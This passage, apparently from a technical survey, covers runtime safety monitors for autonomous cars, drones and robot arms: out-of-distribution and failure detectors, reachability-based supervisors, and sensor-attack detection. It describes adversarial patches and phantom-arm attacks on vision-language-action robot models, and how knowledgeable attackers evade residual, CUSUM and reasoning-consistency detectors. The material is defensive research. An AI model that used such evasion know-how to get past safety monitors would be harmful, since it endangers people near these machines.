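With κ = ½, each factor is 1/(2√p). A p of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, larger values shrink it and smaller ones make it grow. For independent normal frames, the factor averages exactly 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. A single frame with a p of 0.05 multiplies the product by only 2.2, which is no cause for alarm. Six such frames in a row raise it from 1 to 125 in 0.3 s, which is strong evidence even though each frame was only slightly unusual.

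### A simulated braking system

Cai and Koutsoukos tested this idea in a driving simulator in 2020. A car travelling at 90–100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 m ahead. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second used that estimate and the car's speed to brake. The distance network had trained only on light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. When the rain grew heavier, its estimates could be badly wrong. In one episode the error reached almost 11 m and the car crashed, although the simulated rain affected only the images and not the road.

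They had to adapt the martingale because consecutive frames are correlated, which can make the product grow even in normal driving. For the network that maps images to a point, they multiplied the factors over a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames. For the autoencoder, they generated several reconstructions of each frame, computed a martingale M from those, and added up the results over time:

S_new = max(0, S_old + log M − δ)

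The constant δ pulls the total S back towards zero when nothing is wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm when S crosses a threshold. Both versions average over all values of κ, so nobody has to choose one.

Across 200 episodes, both monitors detected all 92 with heavy rain and raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. On average, they detected the rain 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1 s) after it passed the training limit. The sliding-window version took about 2 ms per frame. The autoencoder took 75 ms when it generated 20 reconstructions, longer than the 50 ms control period.

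These are good results for one gradual kind of shift, but they are weak evidence about false alarms in daily use. If the normal episodes lasted about seven seconds each, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos describe, they total only 13 minutes of driving. Even zero false alarms in that time would be compatible with a rate of as many as 14 an hour. The 1-in-100 bound doesn't help either, because it requires independent frames. The sliding window relies on the assumption that frames close together differ mainly by random noise, but a harmless novelty can affect all of them at once. In one normal episode, the autoencoder reproduced a speed-limit sign badly, which pushed the evidence up until the car had passed the sign. The researchers set the alarm thresholds by searching for values that would keep the average delay below 25 frames.

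The delay adds to the stopping distance. If the small vehicle relied on its camera alone, at 10 m/s it would travel 6 to 10 m during a delay of 0.6 to 1 s, before the fallback started to act. The stopping rule requires another 11.2 m, so the images would have to become unfamiliar at least 17 to 22 m from the wall for the alarm to be useful. *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (2021) likewise treats safe emergency braking on a robot as depending jointly on distance, speed and the detector's threshold.

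### Predicting failure in general-purpose robots

A robot with a vision-language-action model is meant to take on new tasks, so an alarm for everything unfamiliar would stop it constantly, often for harmless inputs. It still needs some kind of monitor, because such models succeed on 80–90% of the tasks they trained on and only 30–60% of new ones, according to *SAFE*. Recent detectors are therefore trained on successful and failed runs to predict whether the robot is about to fail. Failed runs are easy to collect when the worst outcome is a dropped bowl, but much harder to collect for cars.

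*SAFE* feeds the activations from the model's last layer into a small network that outputs a failure score. In one version, the score adds up over the run, so weak evidence accumulates much as it does in a martingale. The tests covered two sets of simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot arm. In simulation, the detector reached a ROC-AUC of 81–82% on familiar tasks and added less than a millisecond per step.

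*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also considers what the robot is about to do. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image. Another predicts how the image's features will change if the robot carries out its proposed movements, and estimates the risk in that future state. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high. When the researchers replaced the proposed movements with those from a different run of the same task, the second network's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so it does use the proposed movements. It adds about 14 ms to the 67 ms the robot's own model takes.

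ReAP averaged 80% balanced accuracy across four simulated settings, and the same across cloth folding, plate stacking and cube picking on a real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the first alarm came on average 41% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%. The calibration and test runs used the same settings, so these figures don't show how well ReAP performs if conditions change later.

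Liu and colleagues found that other methods tended to be either early or accurate, but not both. One that measures the model's uncertainty raised its alarms 16% of the way through, but its 53% accuracy was barely better than chance. Another, which combines the unfamiliarity of images with uncertainty about actions, was 81% accurate with a different robot model, but raised its alarms 81% of the way through. They also found that *SAFE* matched ReAP's 87% accuracy with one robot model and raised alarms slightly earlier. With another model, it was 69% accurate, against 77% for ReAP, and took twice as long to raise an alarm.

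In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm as early only if it comes no later than the moment the mistake becomes apparent. If a robot drops a bowl 30% of the way through a run, an alarm at 41% is too late. Their detector, VLA-TuG, reads activations from inside the robot's model, like *SAFE*, but trains only on the part of each failed run before that moment. An AI model labelled these moments from video for about one cent per failed run. The tests covered 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones.

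Early warning looks much harder by this stricter standard than it does from the other figures. Podolinsky and colleagues score a detector by the share of failures it detects early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised random alarms at the start of each run would score 20%. VLA-TuG scored 48–75% on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 39–48% in simulation and 26% on the real robot.

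### When conditions change after calibration

All these detectors set their thresholds on runs from known conditions, and a change in conditions can make those thresholds invalid. Scores that measure only distance from normal activations degrade sharply. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the balanced accuracy of one such score fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones. The learned score in *SAFE* degrades less, with a ROC-AUC of 77–78% on new tasks, only about four points lower than on familiar ones.

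Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the same kind of detector under larger changes, such as clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They kept the detector's signal but added new robot runs to both its training and calibration data, with distracting objects in the scene or a rephrased instruction. This improved detection in all four of their settings, two simulated and two on a real arm. In simulation, changing both the images and the wording helped more than changing either alone.

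In one of the real-robot settings, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Always predicting failure would still have scored higher, at 0.73, because most of the runs failed. F1 is calculated over whole runs, so it doesn't reflect how early an alarm came. The calibration set in that setting contained only 23 successful runs, too few for a conformal threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 24. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may fail under changes unlike the ones they added.

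Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate a detector's threshold to meet two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. If the calibration data can't support both, the method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the target. The engineer knows before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. Where the method did return a threshold, the detector met both targets every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of those trials, compared with at most 21% for standard conformal methods. This is a large improvement, but 14 trials are few, and an engineer can hardly rely on a limit that may fail more than half the time.

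They also give a formula for the chance that an alarm is real. If a share π of runs fail, and the detector flags a share T of failed runs and a share F of successful ones, the chance is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In the experiments, where failures were common, the guaranteed minimum was 58–71%. If failures occurred on only one trip in 1,000, a detector with T = 90% and F = 10% would be right in fewer than 1% of its alarms. Such a monitor can't be allowed to trigger hard braking by itself, but it could prompt a gentler response or, as in the AESOP system, a slower and more careful check.

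### What a detector has to assume

Better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm that sees only normal data can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar data without restrictions on what the unfamiliar inputs may be. "Learn" here means that the algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

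The main obstacle is overlap between normal and abnormal inputs. Suppose some normal images show fog, and a failing camera also produces foggy images. The best response to a foggy image depends on how common the fault is, which can't be learned from normal data. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap. For standard fully connected networks, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to ROC-AUC, so changing the measure of success doesn't avoid them.

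*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the result for inputs that don't overlap holds even for an algorithm that can use any rule and keep collecting normal data until it decides it has enough. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and the algorithm can't tell whether more normal data or something else belongs in them.

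But they also showed which assumptions make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from all normal ones, the monitor can flag any input farther than that from every training example. It will never miss an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate will fall toward zero as the training data grow. If the normal data also fit within a region of known size, the engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection can also work if the probability of inputs varies smoothly.

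The nearest-neighbour score relies on the distance assumption, which is hard to satisfy for raw images. Dividing 20 measurements into ten intervals each gives 10²⁰ combinations to cover. Practitioners therefore usually measure distance between a network's activations, and assume that inputs with different meanings will be far apart there. They may also assume that new failures will resemble past ones, as in *SAFE*, or that they can list the likely changes in advance, as Rajaprakash and colleagues do. Adaptive conformal prediction assumes less about the changes, but it adjusts its threshold only after errors occur.

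An engineer can partly test these assumptions by leaving a known condition, such as night driving, out of the training data and checking whether the monitor detects it. A monitor that detects night images may still miss snow, and Fang and colleagues advise designing different algorithms for different situations.

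## Detecting adversarial inputs

An attacker chooses the input after the engineer has built the detector, and can look for one that the detector misses. Night driving, by contrast, doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so leaving it out of the training data is a fair test. A conformal threshold gives no assurance against an attacker because it limits only false alarms. A detection rate measured on known attacks is only a little more informative, because the next attacker may use a different attack.

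### Stating the threat

Engineers begin with a *threat model*, which specifies the sensors an attacker can alter, how much the attacker can alter them, and what the attacker knows. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) treats a drone's GPS, cameras and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, as possible targets. It notes that attackers can also tamper with the drone's hardware drivers or communication bus.

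The permitted size of the change depends on the sensor. For a position reading, the limit may be a distance in metres. For an image, the threat model may allow a tiny change to every pixel, or any change within a small patch. A defence against one may not work against the other.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary even more. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can alter a car's cameras but cannot inspect or query its driving model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) considers attackers who have the public model on which a company based its robot, but not the company's own version. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) assumes the strongest attacker of the three, who knows the plant model, the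 detector and every measurement, and can alter all the sensors at once. An engineer should usually assume that the attacker knows the defence, since anyone may be able to buy the same vehicle and study it.

### Comparing measurements with the plant model

A vehicle can't jump sideways or gain ten metres in a twentieth of a second. A physical consistency check uses this by predicting each measurement from the plant model and the last command. The *residual* r is the measured value minus the predicted one. Dividing its square by the variance σ² of normal residuals gives

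z = r²/σ²

With several measurements at once, r is a vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals during normal operation, and the formula becomes z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r. Murguia and Ruths make the predictions with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating the state from noisy readings. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement, so the engineer can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold.

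Suppose the small vehicle is 20 m from the wall and approaching it at 10 m/s, and its normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. After one control period, the model predicts a distance of 19.5 m. If the sensor gives 20.1 m, the residual is 0.6 m and z is 9. At 72,000 checks an hour, allowing one false alarm an hour requires a z threshold of about 18.9, or a residual of 0.87 m, so this reading raises no alarm. The 0.87 m threshold is larger than the 0.5 m of sensor error that the stopping rule allows for.

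The chi-squared check looks at one reading at a time and forgets it. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total like the one in Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder monitor:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − b)

The monitor raises an alarm and resets the total when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant b must exceed the number of measurements, which is the average of z in normal operation, or the total drifts upwards even without an attack. A much larger b can hide an attack. Murguia and Ruths give a numerical method for finding the τ that produces a chosen false-alarm rate.

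With b = 2 and τ = 30, the vehicle's monitor would raise less than one false alarm every two hours. If tampering shifts every residual by 0.4 m, the average z rises from 1 to 5, so S gains about 3 per period and reaches 30 in half a second. The chi-squared check, with its threshold of 18.9, would take over five seconds on average to raise an alarm, and the vehicle would have reached the wall long before that.

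That comparison makes CUSUM look better than it is, because an estimator that relies on its sensors gradually absorbs an error and the residual shrinks again. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), residual-based detectors on drones respond well to sudden jumps but can go a long time without raising an alarm under slow drift. Most GPS defences also ignore offsets of up to 10 m because they look like normal GPS error, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). A 10 m error would leave almost no margin for a vehicle that needs 11.2 m to stop.

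Engineers can also look for patterns in the signs of the residuals. Normal residuals are positive about half the time, so the chance of 20 positive ones in a row is roughly one in a million, however small each one is. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a sign-based test that detects some attacks that CUSUM misses. But an attacker with the knowledge that Murguia and Ruths assume can keep z below the threshold indefinitely, so these checks are more reliable for limiting what an attacker can do than for detecting the attack.

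A supervisor that already computes reachable sets can also use them to detect adversarial inputs without assuming Gaussian noise. In *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016), the monitor measures the distance between each vehicle's new reading and the nearest state the vehicle could have reached since the last one. It subtracts a small constant from this distance and feeds the result into a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. After an alarm, a person or a fail-safe controller drives the vehicles.

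### Checking sensors against each other

A second sensor can expose a false reading that the plant model would accept. The plant model predicts how the vehicle moves, but not whether another car is parked ahead. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a check on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the lidar detects a car that isn't there, a thermal camera pointed at the same spot shows only the background temperature.

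The engineer also has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that an ordinary camera may fail to detect a real obstacle in low light, and a simple check would then discard the lidar's correct detection as a phantom. For the vehicle approaching a wall, using the shorter of the two distances is safer. An attacker could still make the vehicle stop unnecessarily, but could not hide the wall by fooling one sensor.

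This protection depends on the sensors remaining independent under attack as well as in normal use. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated false objects that appeared consistently in camera and lidar data, and found that this agreement could mislead the system that combined the two sensors' data.

Wang and colleagues chose a second sensor that is hard to reach from outside. Robot arms measure the angles of their own joints, and an altered camera image doesn't change those measurements. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera, the monitor calculates which parts of the image should contain the arm. It then examines the features that the robot's vision-language-action model has computed from the image, and finds which parts resemble the arm according to those features. The mismatch is

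D = √(Σ πₖdₖ²)

where πₖ is the share of the arm-like evidence found in image region k, and dₖ is the distance from that region to the nearest one where the arm should be. If 80% of the evidence is in the right place and 20% is ten regions away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5 regions. The check needs clean images for reference but no examples of attacks.

### Changing the image and comparing the outputs

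An adversarial change often depends on fine detail, while the content a network should use is more robust. *Feature squeezing* exploits this difference. The monitor runs the network on the original image and on a simplified copy, which might be slightly blurred or have fewer shades of colour. The monitor raises an alarm if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold.

Wang and colleagues compared feature squeezing with their own check and with a distance score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They used simulated tasks and two robot models, OpenVLA and π0. The attacks were adversarial patches and a "phantom" that added a second, ordinary-looking robot arm to the image. The table gives each method's ROC-AUC averaged over four sets of tasks, with a range where there were several patch attacks.

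| Method | OpenVLA, patches | OpenVLA, phantom | π0, patches | π0, phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-sensor check | 99–100% | 97% | 99–100% | 95% |
| Distance score | 94–99% | 78% | 100% | 71% |
| Feature squeezing | 90–93% | 53% | 57–100% | 62% |

The distance score detects strange-looking patches very well. It does much worse on the phantom arm, which resembles an object that appears thousands of times in the training data. Feature squeezing does little better than guessing on the phantom arm, because a robot arm remains recognizable after blurring. The joint-sensor check still works because the phantom arm's position doesn't match the joint readings.

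Engineers can also replace the original image with the simplified one to try to remove the attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Under the strongest attack, OpenPilot overestimated the distance to cars within 20 m by an average of 34 m. Blurring the image reduced the average error to 26 m, which is still too large for safe braking.

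The same blurring could still be a good way to detect attacks. It shifted the average distance estimate by about 9 m under attack, but by only 0.3 m with at most random noise added to the image. These are averages over many frames, so they don't give a detection rate. Randomly resizing and padding the image cut the error to 5 m, but made OpenPilot underestimate the distance to cars 60–80 m away by more than 20 m, even without a serious attack. A monitor that compared outputs before and after resizing and padding would constantly raise false alarms about distant cars.

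Some methods are too slow for real-time use. The simple image changes took about 20 ms per frame, which fits within the vehicle's 50 ms control period. A diffusion model, which reconstructs a clean version of the image, reduced the error to 5 m but took one to two seconds, in which the vehicle would travel 10 to 20 m. Training OpenPilot's network on a mixture of attacks reduced the error to about 6 m without adding runtime, but in one test the retrained network underestimated the distance to far-off cars by 43 m. Chen and colleagues describe no test in which the attacker adapted to a defence.

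### Choosing actions that are good in the worst case

A controller can depend less on detection if it chooses actions that remain good wherever the true state might be. The stopping rule already does this by treating the wall as half a metre closer than measured. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extends the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error.

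Such a controller has a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. It normally takes the action with the highest value at the measured state. Everett and colleagues' method, CARRL, assumes that the true state may be anywhere within a bound ε of the measured one, and chooses

a* = argmaxₐ minₛ Q(s, a), over all s within ε of the measured state

This means finding the lowest value that each action could have within the bound, then taking the action whose lowest value is highest.

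Suppose the small vehicle can continue or brake. At the measured distance, the network assigns continuing a value of 0.9 and braking 0.7, so an ordinary controller continues. But if the wall is as close as the bound allows, continuing is worth only 0.2, while braking is never worth less than 0.6. CARRL therefore brakes, which avoids a crash if the wall is closer than measured and otherwise loses at most a little reward.

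Finding the exact minimum takes too long for most networks, so CARRL passes the whole range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Many artificial neurons output zero below a certain point and rise in a straight line above it. When the range includes that point, CARRL encloses the bent line between two straight ones. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum. In the example, the bounds might be 0.1 for continuing and 0.5 for braking, so CARRL would still brake. Looser bounds could reverse the order and make CARRL choose the worse action.

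The same calculation gives upper bounds, perhaps 0.95 for continuing and 0.8 for braking. The best action for the true state is therefore worth at most 0.95, and braking is worth at least 0.5, so braking is at most 0.45 worse than the best action. This certificate holds for any change within ε, whatever the attacker knows, but it is based on the network's value estimates, which may be wrong.

In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, adversarial measurements reduced an ordinary controller's score from 200, the maximum, to 105. CARRL restored it to 200. The attacks targeted the ordinary controller, not CARRL, so the certificate is better evidence of CARRL's robustness than the scores are. The calculation took only 0.7 ms for the pole and 1.9 ms for a vehicle avoiding another moving agent. A slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time when ε was small.

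Everett and colleagues found that the best ε was usually close to the size of the actual attack, which an engineer won't know, so ε is difficult to choose. In the vehicle simulation, a moderate bound reduced collisions, but a very large one made the vehicle drive away from the other agent and never reach its goal. The method also suits position readings better than camera images with patches, because an attacker who can change some pixels completely is not limited to a small ε. A bound wide enough to cover such changes would probably make every action look bad.

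### What a detection claim implies

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the gap in difficulty between detecting adversarial inputs and classifying them correctly is smaller than it looks. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

His theorem concerns detectors, meaning image classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it. A detector is robust at size ε for a given image if it labels the original correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at ε/2. The classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts,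 and uses the detector's label for that image.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved an image by up to ε/2. The original is within the search area and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the classifier's answer is right.

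The search that turns a detector into a classifier would take far too long to be practical, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that current classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim to detect attacks of size ε should therefore be as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size ε/2. He also proved the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 can be turned into a slow but robust detector at ε. Letting a system reject inputs therefore only roughly doubles the size of attack it can withstand.

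Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. Either the detector was an unrecognized breakthrough, or its designers had tested it with attacks that were too weak. Published detectors have often failed against attackers who know how they work. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already re-examined ten detectors and concluded that adversarial inputs are much harder to detect than researchers had thought.

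Tramèr's check does not cover adversarial patches as they are usually measured. Its proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. Many studies also report their results as a single ROC-AUC figure, from which Tramèr could not derive a useful bound. For patches on robots and cars, the best available evidence is a test in which the attacker knows the defence.

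### Tests on cars, drones and robots

Sahu and colleagues attacked the camera inputs of two driving models in a simulator. In the worst case, one model's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 100 to 0.13. Altering only one frame in eleven still reduced it to 36 in one test. A monitor that waits for alarms in consecutive frames would miss that attack, but a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test could detect it by adding up the signals from the separate altered frames, if each was strong enough.

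Sahu and colleagues' detector compares images from three overlapping cameras with each other and with the previous frame. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 ms for each. However, it had trained on labelled examples of the same three attacks, and Sahu and colleagues state that their attacker did not know about the detector. An out-of-distribution method partly separated the image-blurring attack from normal driving, but not the other two attacks. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 unaltered samples, but the true rate could still be about 0.17%, or 120 an hour at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues left connecting the detector to a fallback controller for future work.

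Two defences for robot arms are designed to restore performance after an attack. With *RECLAIM* (2026), OpenVLA's success rate under three patch attacks rose from 0–9% to 38–55%, but the researchers had generated the patches beforehand, so the attacks could not adapt to the defence. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) tested a patch showing a robot gripper, after training its detector on runs with that same patch. Success rose from 30% to 46% in one setting and from 4% to 34% in another. Success fell to zero when the researchers applied the correction without waiting for the detector, so a false alarm can do as much damage as an attack if the response is drastic.

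There is less to compare for drones. *Secure Safety Filter* proposes a filter meant to guarantee safe flight under sensor attacks, but its theory covers linear systems and applies to drones through a simplified model. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that researchers have no standard set of attacks on inertial sensors for comparing defences, and that deep learning detectors may need more computing power than a small drone carries.

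*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examined a detector for robots that write out their reasoning before they act. The detector checks whether the written reasoning is consistent with the instruction and the robot's movement. Its ROC-AUC was 99.6% against a standard attack but fell to 26% against an attacker who knew what it checked. The second result is worse than guessing because the attacked runs looked more consistent than the normal ones.

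Wang and colleagues' joint-sensor check held up much better. They tested it against an attacker that had full knowledge of the detector and tried to keep the mismatch D low while still disrupting the robot. The attacker could not do both, and the patches that escaped detection did little more harm than a patch of random noise. This is probably because the attacks work by disturbing the model's perception of the arm, and the check relies on that disturbance. The test covered one type of attack, one robot model and one set of simulated tasks, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

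They also tested the defence on a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl, this time with an attack that did not take the defence into account. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without an attack and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence running, the monitor detected the attack in all 20 attempts, and the arm completed 16 of them after the defence masked the suspicious parts of the image. This result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

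Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could escape the check by altering the robot's perception of an object, such as the duck or the bowl, while leaving its perception of the arm intact. An equivalent attack on the small vehicle would shift only the wall's apparent position in the camera image. The vehicle's wheel sensors could confirm how far it had moved, but only another sensor aimed at the wall could show that the camera's estimate was wrong.

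## Bounding future states from the controller's proposed action

Even with a reliable distance reading, a supervisor must determine where the next command could take the vehicle. It can use a model of the plant to compute the reachable set for the proposed command. This doesn't require examining the controller, so the method works the same way for a neural network with a billion parameters as for a few lines of code.

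### From one state to a set of states

The supervisor has to follow every starting state that the sensor error allows, under every disturbance, such as a slope or a gust of wind, whereas an ordinary simulation follows only one starting state.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, give a formal definition. The plant's state x changes at a rate f(x, u, d), where u is the command and d is a disturbance. If the plant starts at x₀, its state at time t is ψ(x₀, u, d, t). The reachable set over a horizon of T seconds is

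R = {ψ(x₀, u, d, t) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, d ∈ D, 0 ≤ t ≤ T}

X₀ contains every starting state within the error bound, D contains every disturbance the engineer allows for, and U, the set of possible commands, contains only the proposed one. The command passes if R contains no unsafe states.

Suppose the small vehicle's controller proposes to hold a speed of 10 m/s, and disturbances can change the vehicle's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Its present position is 0 m, give or take 0.5 m. After one second it has travelled 10 m, give or take 0.25 m from the disturbance, so it is between 9.25 and 10.75 m. If the sensors put the wall at 11 m, the reachable set does not touch it and the supervisor allows the command.

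For most plants, nobody can compute the exact set. Musau and colleagues note that even for a linear plant, an exact answer exists only if the plant's equations have a special structure. Supervisors therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set misses the wall, the true set does too. But the larger set may touch the wall even when the command is harmless, and the fallback may then take over unnecessarily. A thousand simulated runs, by contrast, could all miss a crash that would occur from a state between two of their starting points.

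### The horizon has to include the stop

The vehicle that has just passed the test can still hit the wall. In the worst case, the wall is 10.5 m away when the supervisor approves the command for one control period. During that period, the vehicle travels about 0.5 m and speeds up to 10.025 m/s. At the next check, the reachable set extends past the wall, so the fallback brakes. The vehicle needs 10.05 m to stop but has 10 m left, so it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

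With a disturbance of 0.5 m/s² instead of full acceleration, the stopping rule requires a measured distance of 11.05 m, slightly more than the 11 m available. The 11.05 m is enough only if the disturbance disappears once the vehicle starts to brake. If it persists and reduces the braking to 4.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.2 m, and from 11 m it would hit the wall at over 3 m/s.

The test failed because it covered only one second, while braking from 10 m/s takes two. Assuming the proposed command is held for two seconds would be safe but too restrictive. The vehicle could travel up to 22 m in that time, so the supervisor would forbid cruising even with twice the distance needed to stop. A horizon of 1.05 s works at constant speed, but not for every command. If the controller proposes gentle braking at 2 m/s² with the wall at 10.5 m, the reachable set extends only to 10.2 m after 1.05 s, so the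 command passes even though a safe stop needs 10.85 m.

The reliable method is to propagate the set under the proposed command for one control period, then under the fallback's braking until the vehicle stops. This gives a horizon of about 2.05 s. For the original command, the front edge of the set comes to rest at 11.05 m, so the supervisor correctly rejects the command when the wall is at 11 m.

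*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) defines the best switching rule in the same way. For plants that never come to rest, the calculation can stop as soon as the whole reachable set is inside a core region of states from which recovery is already proved, provided that no part of the set broke a safety rule on the way. For a pendulum, the core could be the states in which it is nearly upright.

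### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

A computer needs a compact description of the set of reachable states. The simplest is a box, which records the lowest and highest value of each state variable. For a car with four state variables, the box consists of eight numbers, and checking whether two boxes overlap takes a few comparisons.

A box leaves out how the variables depend on each other. This does no harm when the vehicle drives straight at a wall, because the state that matters most, farthest forward and fastest, can actually occur. It matters much more when the vehicle turns. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright box about 1.4 times as wide. If the computer then rotates that box by another 45 degrees, it needs a new upright box twice as wide as the original square, even though the square would again fit in a box of its own width. Engineers call this accumulation of excess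 width the *wrapping effect*.

A *zonotope* avoids the problem for rotations. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) defines it by a centre c and a list of vectors called generators:

Z = {c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : each α between −1 and 1}

Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram, and more of them give shapes with more sides. The computer can rotate or stretch a zonotope exactly by applying the same operation to its centre and generators, and it adds a disturbance by appending more generators. According to *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), these two shortcuts make zonotopes fast enough for checks during operation. Star sets add linear constraints to the generators and can describe more shapes. But *Efficient Safety Verification* reports that a star set in a vehicle system contains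 around 100,000 numbers, compared with about ten for a zonotope.

Zonotopes, like boxes, are convex, meaning they have no dents. If a car's heading is uncertain, its possible positions after a few seconds form a curved arc, and a convex shape that encloses the arc must also cover its hollow side. A *Taylor model* can follow the curve because it describes each state variable by a polynomial, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error.

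| Representation | What the computer stores | Where it is tight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Two limits for each variable | Short horizons and little turning | Very low |
| Zonotope | A centre and a list of generators | Linear plants | Low, but rises as generators accumulate |
| Taylor model | A polynomial and an error interval for each variable | Curved sets and longer horizons | High |

Taylor models need steeply more computing resources as the number of variables grows. A fifth-degree polynomial in nine variables has 2,002 coefficients, and each variable needs its own polynomial. Bak and colleagues cite a nine-variable biological model for which every time step took about 300 kilobytes, a lot for a small embedded processor. Jäger and colleagues write that engineers usually run the tight methods for nonlinear plants at design time, because they are too slow to run online.

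Their own wheeled robot follows this division of labour, with a supervisor that relies on recoverable sets computed at design time. To build those sets, the software first treats the whole range of path-following errors as one cell. If the Taylor-model set for that cell doesn't prove a safe recovery, the software splits the cell and tries again, down to a minimum size.

Jäger and colleagues also made the fallback easier to analyse. In the standard version, the robot's speed and the distance it looks ahead along the path depend on each other, which makes the computed sets grow, so they removed this mutual dependence. Predicting one control period ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the analysis. They needed a second simulator, with effects that the equations leave out, to find out how far ahead the supervisor had to predict for the physical robot.

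### An algorithm that can stop at any time

Bak and colleagues compute a crude set of reachable states while the plant is running, then refine it for as long as time allows. Simulating the fallback in advance from every point of a grid and storing the results would avoid this online computation. However, they calculated that this would take 317 million years for an aircraft-like plant with 11 state variables, 100 grid points per variable and a microsecond per simulation.

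Their algorithm uses boxes and a technique called face-lifting, which moves each face of the box outwards as far as any state on it could travel. The engineer supplies a function that gives, for any box, the fastest and slowest rate at which each variable can change. The computer then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a box around the possible present states and a desired time step, such as a tenth of the horizon.
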